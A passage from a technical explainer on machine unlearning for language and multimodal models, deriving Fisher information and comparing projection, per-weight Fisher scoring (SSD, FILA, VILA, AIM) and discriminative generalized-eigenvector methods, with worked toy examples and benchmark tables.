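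Activation-based projection removes more of the update than necessary. For a single layer and one token from each set, the overlap between forget and retain gradients is the product $(\delta_f\cdot\delta_r)(h_f\cdot h_r)$, so an update is harmless if either factor is zero. The projection makes the second factor zero whatever the value of the first, so it also blocks changes along shared activations that would not have affected the retained loss. This matters most for prompts with a shared template, which produce similar activations at many tokens.

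Xie and colleagues observed that such a projection did not separate the two sets in practice. They applied it to a small probe model that was learning the forget data, not to a model that was unlearning. The probe's answers to forget prompts were meant to differ from those of a frozen copy and so reveal which prompts concern the forget set. Training was therefore supposed to lower the forget loss without changing behaviour on retained prompts. The training rule projected the updates away from the main directions of the retained activations, but the retain loss still fell along with the forget loss. An unlearning update moves the other way, so if it lies along the same shared directions, one would expect both losses to rise together.

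Xie and colleagues conclude that the two sets share update directions, and that removing all the directions associated with retained data would also remove part of the signal that distinguishes the forget prompts. The losses moved together, which is evidence that the projection let some shared change through. This could have happened because directions below the energy threshold were unprotected or because both matrices of the adapter were changing. Loss of useful signal is a plausible further consequence of the overlap, but the two loss curves do not measure it. A projection can have both faults if it blocks directions needed to forget the target and misses others that both sets use.

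The severity of the problem varies by split. On TOFU's smallest split, with two authors to forget, the projected probe still distinguished forget prompts from retain prompts well. Wang and colleagues also found plenty of signal left on that split. When they tightened their threshold from 0.01 to 0.001, which leaves fewer directions for forgetting, the ROUGE-L score on forgotten answers rose only from 0.318 to 0.332. On the next split, with ten authors to forget, the projected update again lowered this score to about that of the retrained reference. But forget quality was below one in a million, so the truth ratios still clearly distinguished the updated model from the retrained one.

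Tuning the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a threshold on retained activations selects directions only by how much retained data use them. Suppose two directions matter equally to retained prompts, but one has a hundred times the effect of the other on forget prompts. The projection keeps both or removes both, whatever the threshold. To tell them apart, a method must also measure their effect on the forget set and choose directions by the ratio of the two effects.

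## What does Fisher information measure, and can it sort single weights into forget and retain?

Fisher information measures how much a model's output distribution changes when its weights change slightly. An unlearning method has to compare this effect on the forget set with the effect on the retain set, which can be done by computing Fisher information on each. Scoring each weight separately takes the least computation. These scores were enough to remove whole classes from image classifiers with little damage. In language models, they have improved most results on TOFU but few on WMDP, and they cannot separate two sets of prompts that use the same weights in different combinations.

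### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

Suppose the weights change from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta$. The KL divergence between the outputs before and after is

$$\text{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x)-\log p_{\theta+\Delta}(y|x)\big]$$

The average runs over answers $y$ drawn from the model itself, as it was before the change. Expanding the second logarithm to second order in $\Delta$ gives

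$$\text{KL}\approx-\Delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p_\theta]-\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2\log p_\theta]\,\Delta$$

The first-order term vanishes because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p_\theta]=\sum_y p_\theta\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta}{p_\theta}=\nabla\sum_y p_\theta=\nabla 1=0$$

In the second-order term, $\nabla^2\log p_\theta$ equals $\nabla^2 p_\theta/p_\theta$ minus $\nabla\log p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta^\top$. The first of these parts averages to zero for the same reason, which leaves

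$$\text{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta^\top\big]$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ has one row and one column for every weight. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, describe it as the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the KL divergence. In a language model, $y$ is the next token, and the Fisher matrix of a data set is the average over all positions in all its prompts.

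The Fisher information matrix is useful before unlearning starts, when the gradient of the KL divergence is still zero and gives GU no directions to avoid. The matrix is the second derivative of that divergence, which is not zero at this point, so it shows in advance which weight changes will disturb the outputs.

A toy model with two weights shows how this works. It answers a question with yes or no, and its log-odds of yes are $w_1+w_2$. When both answers are equally likely,

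$$F=\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising both weights by 0.1 moves the log-odds by 0.2. The formula gives a KL divergence of $\frac12\cdot\frac14\cdot0.2^2=0.005$, and the exact value is 0.00499. Raising $w_1$ by 0.1 and lowering $w_2$ by 0.1 gives a divergence of zero, because the two changes cancel.

### Observed answers in place of sampled ones

Most unlearning methods that claim to use Fisher information compute something else. The definition requires answers sampled from the model, but the empirical Fisher takes the observed answer $y_n$ from the data:

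$$\tilde F=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\nabla\log p_\theta(y_n|x_n)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_n|x_n)^\top$$

The empirical Fisher $\tilde F$ is convenient because ordinary training already computes gradients on observed answers. Kunstner and colleagues suspect it is popular largely because software libraries make the true Fisher $F$ awkward to obtain. They object that $\tilde F$ is not even a noisy estimate of $F$, since the observed answers do not come from the model's own distribution. The two agree only if the model can match the process that generated the data and has seen enough data for its size, and neither condition is likely to hold for a large neural network.

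In the toy model, $F$ is the matrix of ones multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the observed answer. The empirical version multiplies the same matrix by $(1-p)^2$:

| Probability of the observed answer | Factor in the true Fisher | Factor in the empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The empirical value is 99 times too small for an answer the model has nearly memorised and nine times too large for one to which it gives a low probability. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, in general, the empirical Fisher goes to zero when a model fits its data perfectly, while the curvature of the loss usually does not. A near-perfect fit is normal in unlearning. For example, a model fine-tuned on TOFU gives the correct answers an average probability above 0.99. Dividing forget scores by retain scores cancels part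 of the error if the model has memorised both sets equally well. If it has memorised only the forget set, the ratio understates how much the forget set depends on each weight.

Kunstner and colleagues also compared the two matrices for training simple linear models. On one classification data set they led to similar updates, but on a regression data set about Boston the updates sometimes pointed in almost opposite directions. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the empirical Fisher as "considerably less useful" for representing curvature. Sampling a single answer from the model for each prompt avoids this problem, because it gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

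### One score for each weight

Nobody can store the full matrix for a large model. With 7 billion weights it would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. The usual shortcut keeps only the diagonal,

$$F_{ii}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

which gives each weight one importance score per data set. The score says how much the outputs react when that weight changes and all others stay fixed.

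The discarded entries record how weights act together. In the toy model, both diagonal entries are 1/4, so the diagonal alone gives a divergence of 0.0025 whether both weights rise by 0.1 or one rises and the other falls by 0.1. The true divergence is 0.005 in the first case and zero in the second.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

An early method built on such scores is Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) introduced in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*. They wanted to find weights that hold specialised information about the forget set, such as the identity of one person, and to leave alone the weights that recognise people in general. Setting every weight with a non-zero forget score to zero would wreck the model, because most weights matter at least a little to both sets. SSD therefore compares each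 weight's score on the forget set, $F^f_i$, with its score on the whole training set, $F^D_i$. It selects the weight if

$$F^f_i>\alpha F^D_i$$

and multiplies each selected weight by

$$\beta_i=\min\left(\lambda\frac{F^D_i}{F^f_i},\,1\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how specialised a weight must be, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it survives. There is no further training. The next table applies the rules to four invented weights, with the settings that Foster and colleagues used for small photographs of objects and for faces:

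| Score, all training data | Score, forget set | Ratio | Objects ($\alpha=10$, $\lambda=1$) | Faces ($\alpha=50$, $\lambda=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.5 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.020 | 0.160 | 8 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.010 | 0.200 | 20 | × 0.05 | unchanged |
| 0.002 | 0.160 | 80 | × 0.0125 | × 0.00125 |

SSD needed different settings for faces because faces resemble each other much more than rockets resemble mushrooms. With these settings, it changes fewer weights but shrinks the ones it selects almost to zero.

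Using the whole training set as the reference avoids recomputing its scores for each deletion request and limits the ratio. If the forget set is a tenth of the training data, a weight's average score over all the data is at least a tenth of its forget score, so the ratio can't exceed 10. On TOFU's largest split, with only the TOFU data as reference, the setting for objects would select no weights.

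Foster and colleagues tested SSD on two kinds of image classifier. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the smaller one, ResNet18:

| What to forget | Forget set: before | Forget set: retrained | Forget set: SSD | Retain set: before | Retain set: retrained | Retain set: SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, one class of 100 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| One celebrity's face, of 105 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
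| Pictures of the sea, part of a broader class | 96.3 | 91.5 | 75.4 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| 100 random images | 95.3 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 88.7 |

SSD made the model forget rockets by changing only 1.7 per cent of the weights. In the same researchers' tests, Fisher Forgetting, an earlier method that adds noise to weights according to their importance, reduced accuracy on retained images to between 1 and 13 per cent.

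SSD did less well when forgotten and retained images had the same label. A model retrained without the pictures of the sea still classifies most of them correctly, because it learned from other pictures in the broader class, but accuracy after SSD was 16 points lower. When the images to forget were chosen at random, accuracy fell about as much on the retain set as on the forget set, although results varied by several points between runs. Foster and colleagues leave the problem of significant overlap in importance scores for random subsets to future work.

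### Fisher scores as a starting point for adapters

Foster and colleagues did not test any language model. In 2025, Cha and colleagues applied the same kind of ratio to language models in FILA, a method that uses it to choose the starting values of a low-rank adapter. As Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, FILA divides each weight's forget score by its retain score. It then looks for adapter matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product approximates the original weight matrix, giving more importance to entries with a high ratio. Training therefore starts with an adapter that represents the part of the matrix most relevant to the forget set.

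A later method, VILA, corrects an error that comes from using observed answers. Fisher information is the variance of the gradient. Squared gradients measure that variance only when the average gradient is zero, which is true for answers sampled from the model but not for observed answers. VILA also reduced the GPU time needed to prepare the Llama-2-7B adapter on TOFU's largest split from 23.3 hours with FILA to 0.8 hours.

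Both methods still begin with one score per weight. Xiao and colleagues hypothesise that this limits them because of superposition, the tendency of neural networks to represent many more features than they have units. A single weight then contributes to several features, and if some concern the forget set and others the retain set, its score is high on both.

A second question for the toy model shows the problem in its purest form. Let the log-odds for the question to forget be $w_1+w_2$, as before, and let those for a retained question be $w_1-w_2$:

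$$F_f=\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad F_r=\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

All four diagonal entries are 1/4, so each weight has a ratio of 1 and neither looks specific to the forget set. Changing either weight alone disturbs both answers equally, but raising both by the same amount changes only the answer to forget. The importance scores don't show this separation because they measure each weight on its own. If both questions depended on $w_1+w_2$, the diagonals would be the same, but no direction would separate the questions.

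*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such overlap is common. Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues reported in 2024 that attribution methods, which trace an output to the units responsible, pick out largely the same neurons for different memorised texts. But the amount of overlap depends on what the two sets contain. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports low Fisher overlap between identity knowledge and visual attributes in multimodal models, which take images as well as text. A person's name and the glasses in a photograph are different kinds of information, whereas two authors' birthplaces are the same kind.

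### A representation-based alternative

Xiao and colleagues' own method, ReGLU, compares activations instead of weights. It looks for a weight change $\Delta W$ that alters a layer's output strongly on forget inputs and weakly on retained ones:

$$\max_{\Delta W}\;(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\|\Delta W x\|^2-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\|\Delta W x\|^2$$

The solution sets the adapter's starting values. During training, a penalty keeps the columns of $B$ at right angles to the main directions of the layer's retained outputs. This protection is weaker than the projection on a layer's inputs, which keeps $\Delta W h_r$ at zero, because $\Delta W h_r$ can still be large if it points away from those main directions.

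The comparison with FILA and VILA used two forget objectives. One is gradient difference. The other, the inverted hinge loss, lowers the probability of the correct token and raises that of the likeliest alternative, and has a lower limit, unlike gradient ascent. For every method Xiao and colleagues kept the checkpoint that forgot most among those with at least 95 per cent of the original utility. The WMDP columns give average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions for Zephyr-7B, where lower is better. The TOFU columns give the logarithm of forget quality for Llama-2-7B, averaged over the three splits, where higher is better:

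| Adapter | WMDP, gradient difference | WMDP, inverted hinge | TOFU, gradient difference | TOFU, inverted hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 54.6 | 54.6 | −11.3 | −11.3 |
| Ordinary start | 47.7 | 47.2 | −10.1 | −11.3 |
| FILA | 50.2 | 48.8 | −9.7 | −6.9 |
| VILA | 38.1 | 51.0 | −10.3 | −7.2 |
| ReGLU | 35.1 | 41.4 | −8.9 | −2.4 |

On WMDP, starting from Fisher scores was worse than an ordinary start in three of four cases. On TOFU it usually helped, especially with the inverted hinge loss, so the scores carry some information even about data that look alike. ReGLU has the best average in every column, though it is not the best in every comparison. With ten authors to forget, its best value for Llama-2-7B was −5.4, so the test still clearly distinguished the model from the retrained reference.

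These results support ReGLU more strongly than they support the explanation. FILA and VILA only choose a starting point, whereas ReGLU also adds a penalty throughout training. When Xiao and colleagues removed the penalty, WMDP accuracy (lower is better) was 39.9 per cent with gradient difference, slightly worse than VILA's 38.1. With the inverted hinge loss it was 44.0 per cent, still better than both Fisher-based methods. The adapter's angle to the retained outputs shows a similar pattern. On a scale where 1 means right angles throughout, ReGLU scored 0.87 with the penalty and 0.82 without it, and VILA also scored 0.82. Part of ReGLU's advantage therefore comes from protecting retained outputs during training, and the same protection could be added to a Fisher-based start.

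### Does unlearning change the weights that store the facts?

Another test of sorting weights is whether it finds the ones that store the target fact. According to Boglioni and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that success in model editing did not depend causally on changing the weights a localization method had selected, and Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same for unlearning. But in an ordinary model nobody knows where a fact is stored, and comparing one localization method with another only shows whether the two agree.

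For LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues therefore controlled which weights could learn which facts. They continued training language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on a group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set, so training on the facts to forget and training on the facts to keep changed different weights.

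The researchers then ran an unlearning method and scored each weight by how it had changed. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A value of 0.5 means that the method found the right weights no better than chance. They tested three methods:

- SimNPO updates all weights and makes no attempt at localization.
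- MemFlex uses gradients to find the modules where forget and retain knowledge diverge, and updates only those.
- AlphaEdit edits certain middle layers and projects the edit away from the directions that preserved knowledge uses.

On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO had the highest AUC of the three, at 0.515. It also forgot the most, but lost some general ability. Boglioni and colleagues gave a fourth method the true locations, and it reached an AUC of 0.915. This method used plain gradient difference but changed only the weights of the forget groups. It forgot the addresses and kept retained performance high, even though gradient difference does badly on TOFU when it can change every weight.

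Precise localization also made the forgetting last longer. Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model further on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten email addresses 200 times. The model unlearned using the true storage locations output the fewest addresses, while the models from MemFlex and AlphaEdit output many. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the method given the true locations, so finding the storage weights is not always necessary.

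LACUNA may be a harder test than most real cases. Its storage weights are scattered at random, so they form no pattern that a method could recognise. Recalling a planted fact also depends on ordinary weights that process the question, and a method that disrupts those can suppress the answer without changing the weights that store it. None of the three methods uses Fisher scores, although MemFlex takes a similar approach. The experiment shows that sorting single weights works very well when training has already separated them, but ordinary training does not separate them.

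In early trials, some methods forgot poorly when the forget and retain sets contained the same type of detail, so all the published experiments test different types, such as email addresses in one set and birth cities in the other. AlphaEdit could not forget selectively when the two sets had a similar structure. Stronger settings lowered performance on both almost equally, despite the projection.

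### A cached Fisher matrix as a constraint

Fisher information can be used to estimate how much each weight change would damage retained behaviour, which is less demanding than using it to decide which weights belong to the forget set. The forget gradient can then be adjusted to favour the least damaging changes. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) do this in *AIM*, a method for multimodal models that have memorised facts about people in photographs. They assume that someone has asked for deletion and that the images of everyone else are no longer available.

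AIM works in two stages. The first leaves the model unchanged and learns a pattern that, when added to photographs of the person to forget, makes the model respond that it does not know them. The second keeps the language model fixed and trains the vision encoder, which turns an image into features, to produce the same features for the plain photographs as for the altered ones.

In the second stage, each step should lower the forget loss as much as possible without exceeding a limit $\epsilon$ on the disturbance to retained images. The solution is the forget gradient multiplied by the inverse of the retain matrix:

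$$\min_\Delta\; g_f^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta^\top F_r\Delta\le\epsilon\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\Delta=-\eta\,F_r^{-1}g_f$$

Lee and colleagues need to compute $F_r$ without the retained images, so they store the Fisher matrix for all people when fine-tuning ends. When a deletion request arrives, they compute the matrix for the people to be forgotten, whose images they have, and subtract it from the stored one. They average over each person's photographs before summing across people, so that someone with many photographs doesn't get more protection. In a check, the matrix left after subtraction had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with one computed directly from the retained people's images.

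Their matrix differs from the one derived above, because it measures how far the image features move and not how far the output distribution does. It is also diagonal. They add the average entry $\bar F$ to every entry so that none is close to zero, and each weight moves by

$$\Delta_i=-\eta\,\frac{g_{f,i}}{F_{r,i}+\bar F}$$

For equal forget gradients, a weight with average retain importance moves half as far as a weight with none, and a weight with ten times the average moves an eleventh as far. This gradual scaling avoids the hard threshold in SSD, but it is set separately for each weight, so it cannot account for combinations of changes whose effects on retained images cancel.

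One of the benchmarks, ReMem, counts how often the model's answer contains the correct keyword. These are the percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B after forgetting 10 per cent of the people:

| Method | Uses retained data | Forgotten people | Forgotten people, new images and wording | Retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 91.7 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Gradient ascent | no | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
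| NPO | no | 0.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| AIM | no | 38.3 | 35.1 | 78.8 |
| MANU | yes | 20.0 | 25.6 | 98.4 |

Unlike gradient ascent and NPO, AIM did not destroy the model. But MANU, which removes selected neurons and has access to retained data, forgot more of the target data than AIM while preserving more of the rest. On the other benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, AIM preserved almost everything, including much of what it should have removed. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people fell only from 43.2 to 39.2 per cent. Lee and colleagues attribute AIM's shallow forgetting on another ReMem measure to the constraint, which keeps each step small.

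AIM also assumes that $F_r$ stays roughly the same while the weights change. Lee and colleagues tested this by comparing the diagonal scores before and after unlearning:

| Share of people forgotten | Cosine, retain scores | Cosine, forget scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 15% | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Lee and colleagues regard the shift on the retain side as modest and the larger one on the forget side as intended. That reading is generous, because a cosine of 0.67 means that the relative importance of many weights changed considerably. Importance scores are never negative, so even two unrelated lists have a positive cosine, about 0.5 if the scores in both follow an exponential distribution. Lee and colleagues accept that the approximation may fail with larger steps or longer training. Updating the retain scores during training would correct for the drift, but that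 requires the retained images that AIM is designed to do without.

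## How are directions specific to the target computed?

A direction is specific to the target if moving the weights along it changes the model's outputs much more on forget prompts than on retain prompts. Xie and colleagues find these discriminative directions by computing a Fisher matrix for each set of prompts and ranking directions by the ratio of their effect on forget prompts to their effect on retain prompts. If the sample of retain prompts is too limited, the ranking can make a harmful direction look harmless. The ranking also doesn't determine whether to move forwards or backwards along a direction, so the update has to take the sign from the forget gradient.

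### Maximising the ratio

Let $F_f$ and $F_r$ be the average Fisher matrices of the forget set and the retain set. For a small weight change $\Delta$, half of $\Delta^\top F_f\Delta$ is approximately the KL divergence between old and new outputs on forget prompts, and half of $\Delta^\top F_r\Delta$ is the same quantity on retain prompts. Xie and colleagues want the largest forget-side change for a fixed budget $\rho$ of retain-side change:

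$$\max_{\Delta}\;\Delta^\top F_f\,\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta^\top F_r\,\Delta\le\rho$$

In practice, this problem has no finite solution. $F_r$ comes from a few thousand prompts at most, while an adapter can have millions of weights, so most directions have no measured effect on retained prompts. A change along one of them could be as long as one likes without using any of the budget. Xie and colleagues therefore replace $F_r$ with $C=F_r+\mu I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the damping factor $\mu$ is a positive constant. The cost of a change becomes

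$$\Delta^\top C\,\Delta=\Delta^\top F_r\,\Delta+\mu\|\Delta\|^2$$

so a long change costs something even if it has no measured effect.

At the best $\Delta$, no small adjustment can increase the forget-side change without exceeding the budget. This is only possible if the gradients of the two quantities, $2F_f\Delta$ and $2C\Delta$, are parallel. The solution $v$ therefore satisfies

$$F_f\,v=\lambda\,C\,v$$

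for some number $\lambda$. This is a generalized eigenvalue problem. An ordinary eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches without turning. A generalized eigenvector is one for which two matrices give parallel results. Multiplying both sides by $v^\top$ and rearranging shows what $\lambda$ means:

$$\lambda=\frac{v^\top F_f\,v}{v^\top C\,v}$$

The value $\lambda$ is the ratio of the forget-side change to the damped retain-side change. Many vectors can satisfy the equation, and the one with the largest $\lambda$ solves the original problem.

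The weight changes that stay within the allowed damage to retained behaviour form an ellipsoid around the current weights, long in directions that do little damage and short in directions that do more. Rescaling by $C^{1/2}$ turns this ellipsoid into a sphere, and we then look for the direction in which a step of fixed length most affects the forget data. The ordinary eigenvectors of the rescaled forget matrix, $C^{-1/2}F_fC^{-1/2}$, give the answer, and undoing the rescaling turns them into the vectors $v$.

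The budget $\rho$ affects the length of the change but not its direction (quadrupling $\rho$ doubles the length), so the algorithm doesn't need a value for $\rho$.

A forget set with many facts needs more than one direction. Xie and colleagues choose $k$ directions together, as the columns of a matrix $V$, to maximise the sum of their forget-side effects under the condition $V^\top CV=I$. Without this condition, the best choice would be the same direction $k$ times. They prove that the solution is the eigenvectors with the $k$ largest values of $\lambda$.

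The criterion can separate questions even when scores for single weights fail to. In the toy model with two weights, the answer to forget depends on $w_1+w_2$ and the answer to keep depends on $w_1-w_2$. With a damping factor of 0.01, changing either weight alone gives a ratio of 0.96, so neither looks specific to the forget set, whereas raising both by the same amount gives a ratio of 50.

### A worked example

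Four directions with invented numbers show how the ratio differs from a retain-only projection. The directions don't interact, so both Fisher matrices are diagonal and each direction has one forget response and one retain response:

| Direction | Forget response | Retain response | Ratio, $\mu=0.1$ | Ratio, $\mu=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared template | 9 | 8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Target-specific content | 4 | 1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
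| Weak | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Noise | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

Choosing the direction with the largest forget response would select the shared template, which matters almost as much to retained prompts. A projection that protects 95 per cent of the retain energy would avoid the template but also lose the target. The template accounts for only 88 per cent of the total retain response of 9.05, so the projection has to protect the target direction as well to reach 95 per cent. That leaves 0.03 of the total forget response of 13.03, or 0.2 per cent.

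With $\mu=0.1$, the ratio selects the target-specific direction. A step along this direction that causes a KL divergence of 0.02 on forget prompts causes a divergence of 0.005 on retain prompts. A step along the template direction with the same effect on forget prompts causes a divergence of 0.018 on retain prompts.

### What damping does

With $\mu=0.001$, the noise direction has by far the largest ratio. Its forget response is tiny, but the denominator is close to zero. The zero in its retain column shows only that none of the sampled prompts depend on this direction, and others may. The noise direction also requires a much longer step. A forget-side divergence of 0.02 needs a step of length 2 along it, compared with 0.1 along the target direction. An approximation for small changes is hard to trust at 20 times the distance. Damping counters both problems by penalizing step length.

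Too much damping is also harmful. In this example, the target direction has the highest ratio when $\mu$ is between about 0.0025 and 4.6. Above 4.6, the template direction has the highest ratio. Adding the same $\mu$ to both retain terms makes them proportionally closer, so the template's larger forget response gives it the higher ratio.

In general, as $\mu$ approaches zero, the method considers only directions at right angles to every sampled retain gradient and ranks them by forget response, which is a strict retain-only projection. As $\mu$ grows, the retain set loses its influence and the method increasingly favours the directions with the strongest forget response, regardless of their effect on retained answers. The discriminative criterion is useful between these extremes.

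Xie and colleagues set $\mu$ in proportion to the scale of the retain matrix, which is sensible because the right value depends on the size of the gradients. But in a large adapter, different measures of scale can give very different values. If 1,200 of 5 million directions have a retain response of 1 and the rest have a response of 0, the largest response is 1 and the average is 0.00024. The paper's sensitivity tests vary the number of directions, the sample sizes and the adapter's rank, but not $\mu$.

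ReGLU, which compares activations, maximises a weighted difference of the two effects, so it avoids dividing by small numbers. This rules out the noise direction, whose forget response is tiny. However, the choice of direction depends on the weights. In the example, the target direction scores higher with equal weights, but the template direction scores higher (2.2 against 2.0) with weights of 0.6 for forgetting and 0.4 for retention.

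### Computing the directions from samples

An adapter with 5 million weights has Fisher matrices with 25 trillion entries. Xie and colleagues never build these matrices and work with individual gradients instead:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each sampled answer at the starting weights $w_0$. The $N_f$ forget gradients become the columns of $G_f$, and the $N_r$ retain gradients become the columns of $G_r$.
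2. Compute $Z=C^{-1}G_f$ by a shortcut that never forms $C$.
3. Find the top $k$ eigenvectors $u_i$ of the small matrix $\Phi=\frac{1}{N_f}G_f^\top Z$.
4. Convert each one into a direction in the space of weights, $v_i=Zu_i$.
5. Orthonormalize these directions, which means replacing them with unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the same space. The new vectors are the columns of $Q$.

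The gradients come from observed answers, so these are empirical Fisher matrices: $F_f$ becomes $\frac{1}{N_f}G_fG_f^\top$, and $F_r$ has the same form.

The small matrix is sufficient because $F_fv$ is always a combination of forget gradients. If $F_fv=\lambda Cv$ and $\lambda$ is not zero, then $Cv$ is also such a combination, so $v=C^{-1}G_fu$ for some list of coefficients $u$. Substituting this expression for $v$ into the original equation gives $\Phi u=\lambda u$. The algorithm therefore searches for $u$, which has one entry per forget sample, instead of $v$, which has 5 million. This also means that the number of useful directions can't exceed the number of forget samples.

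The shortcut for $C^{-1}$ is the Woodbury identity:

$$C^{-1}=\frac{1}{\mu}I-\frac{1}{\mu^2N_r}\,G_r\,S^{-1}G_r^\top,\qquad S=I+\frac{1}{\mu N_r}\,G_r^\top G_r$$

In directions orthogonal to every retain gradient, $C$ multiplies by $\mu$, so its inverse divides by $\mu$. The remaining term corrects this for directions spanned by the retain gradients. The only matrix to invert is $S$, which has one row per retain sample. Xie and colleagues used 600 forget and 1,200 retain samples in their WMDP experiments, so $\Phi$ had 600 rows and $S$ had 1,200.

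The earlier model with a forget gradient of (3, 1) and a retain gradient of (1, −2) is small enough to check by hand. With $\mu=0.1$, $S$ is the single number $1+5/0.1=51$, and

$$Z=10\,(3,1)-\tfrac{100}{51}(1,-2)\approx(28.0,\,13.9)$$

This points in almost the same direction as (2.8, 1.4), the result of the retain-only projection. The projection subtracts 0.2 times the retain gradient from the forget gradient. Ignoring overall scale, the damped version subtracts $1/(5+\mu)$ times the retain gradient instead. This factor is 0.196 at $\mu=0.1$ but only 0.067 at $\mu=10$, where the result stays close to the direction of the original forget gradient.

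### Turning directions into an update

Once the directions are known, each update keeps only the part of the forget gradient that lies in their span:

$$\bar g_f=QQ^\top g_f$$

Xie and colleagues add $\beta$ times the ordinary retain gradient and take a training step on the probe model. An unlearning method could apply the same projection to gradient ascent on the model itself.

The projection restricts the update to the span of the chosen directions. Orthonormalizing the directions preserves their span but discards their ratios, so the projection treats a direction with a ratio of 1.1 the same as one with a ratio of 3.6. In the example with $\mu=0.1$, choosing two directions includes the template direction as well as the target direction. Suppose the average forget gradient has a component of 2 along the template and 1 along the target. The projection keeps both components at full size,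 and the resulting step changes forget outputs only 1.2 times as much as retain outputs. A step along the target direction alone would reach a ratio of 4.

Multiplying the gradient by $C^{-1}$ would keep the weighting. It shrinks the template component to 0.25 and the target component to 0.91, which raises the ratio to 2.9. Lee and colleagues use this kind of update in AIM, though only with a diagonal matrix. Their step is also a special case of the criterion, because $C^{-1}g_f$ is the only direction with a non-zero ratio when $F_f$ is replaced with $g_fg_f^\top$, which uses only the average forget gradient. Xie and colleagues use a separate gradient for each example, which gives more directions but loses the weighting between them.

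The number of directions $k$ therefore matters. If $k$ is too small, some facts in the forget set have no direction along which the model can change, and if it is too large, the directions include the template again.

### The missing sign

The Fisher matrix measures how much the outputs change, not whether the change is good or bad. $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ have the same ratio, although one may make the correct answer more likely and the other less likely.

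On the forget side, the projected gradient resolves this. A small step along $QQ^\top g_f$ changes the forget loss in proportion to $g_f^\top QQ^\top g_f=\|Q^\top g_f\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step cannot lower the loss to first order. But the gradient is an average and can vanish along a direction that the criterion selected. If half of the forget examples have a gradient of 2 along a direction and the other half have −2, the Fisher response is 4 but the average gradient is zero, so the update does not move the model along that direction. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem for image features. If the desired changes point in unrelated directions for different photographs, the average gradient is close to zero and the update becomes meaningless.

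On the retain side, the criterion counts improvements as costs. It also doesn't ensure that the final step leaves the retain loss unchanged, because the selected directions can overlap with the retain gradient. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) uses the gradients themselves, whose signs show which way each loss moves:

$$\max_{\delta}\;g_f^\top\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_r^\top\delta=0,\quad\|\delta\|\le\rho$$

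The solution removes the component of the forget gradient along the average retain gradient and lengthens the rest to the full size $\rho$. This multiplies the gain in forget loss by $\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. At a cosine of 0.84, the factor is 0.54, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary projection, which doesn't restore the length. The constraint protects only the average retain loss, so individual retained answers can still get worse.

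In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use the sign of the gradients indirectly. For each weight matrix, their method, SSU, adds the gradients of a forget objective and a retain objective, both of which training lowers. It then splits the sum into directions by singular value decomposition and drops those with the smallest singular values. If the two gradients are large along a direction but their sum is small, they must nearly cancel, so a step that helps one objective harms the other. For example, components of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, while 3 and 2.9 add up to 5.9. Squaring the components first, as a Fisher matrix does, would remove this difference.

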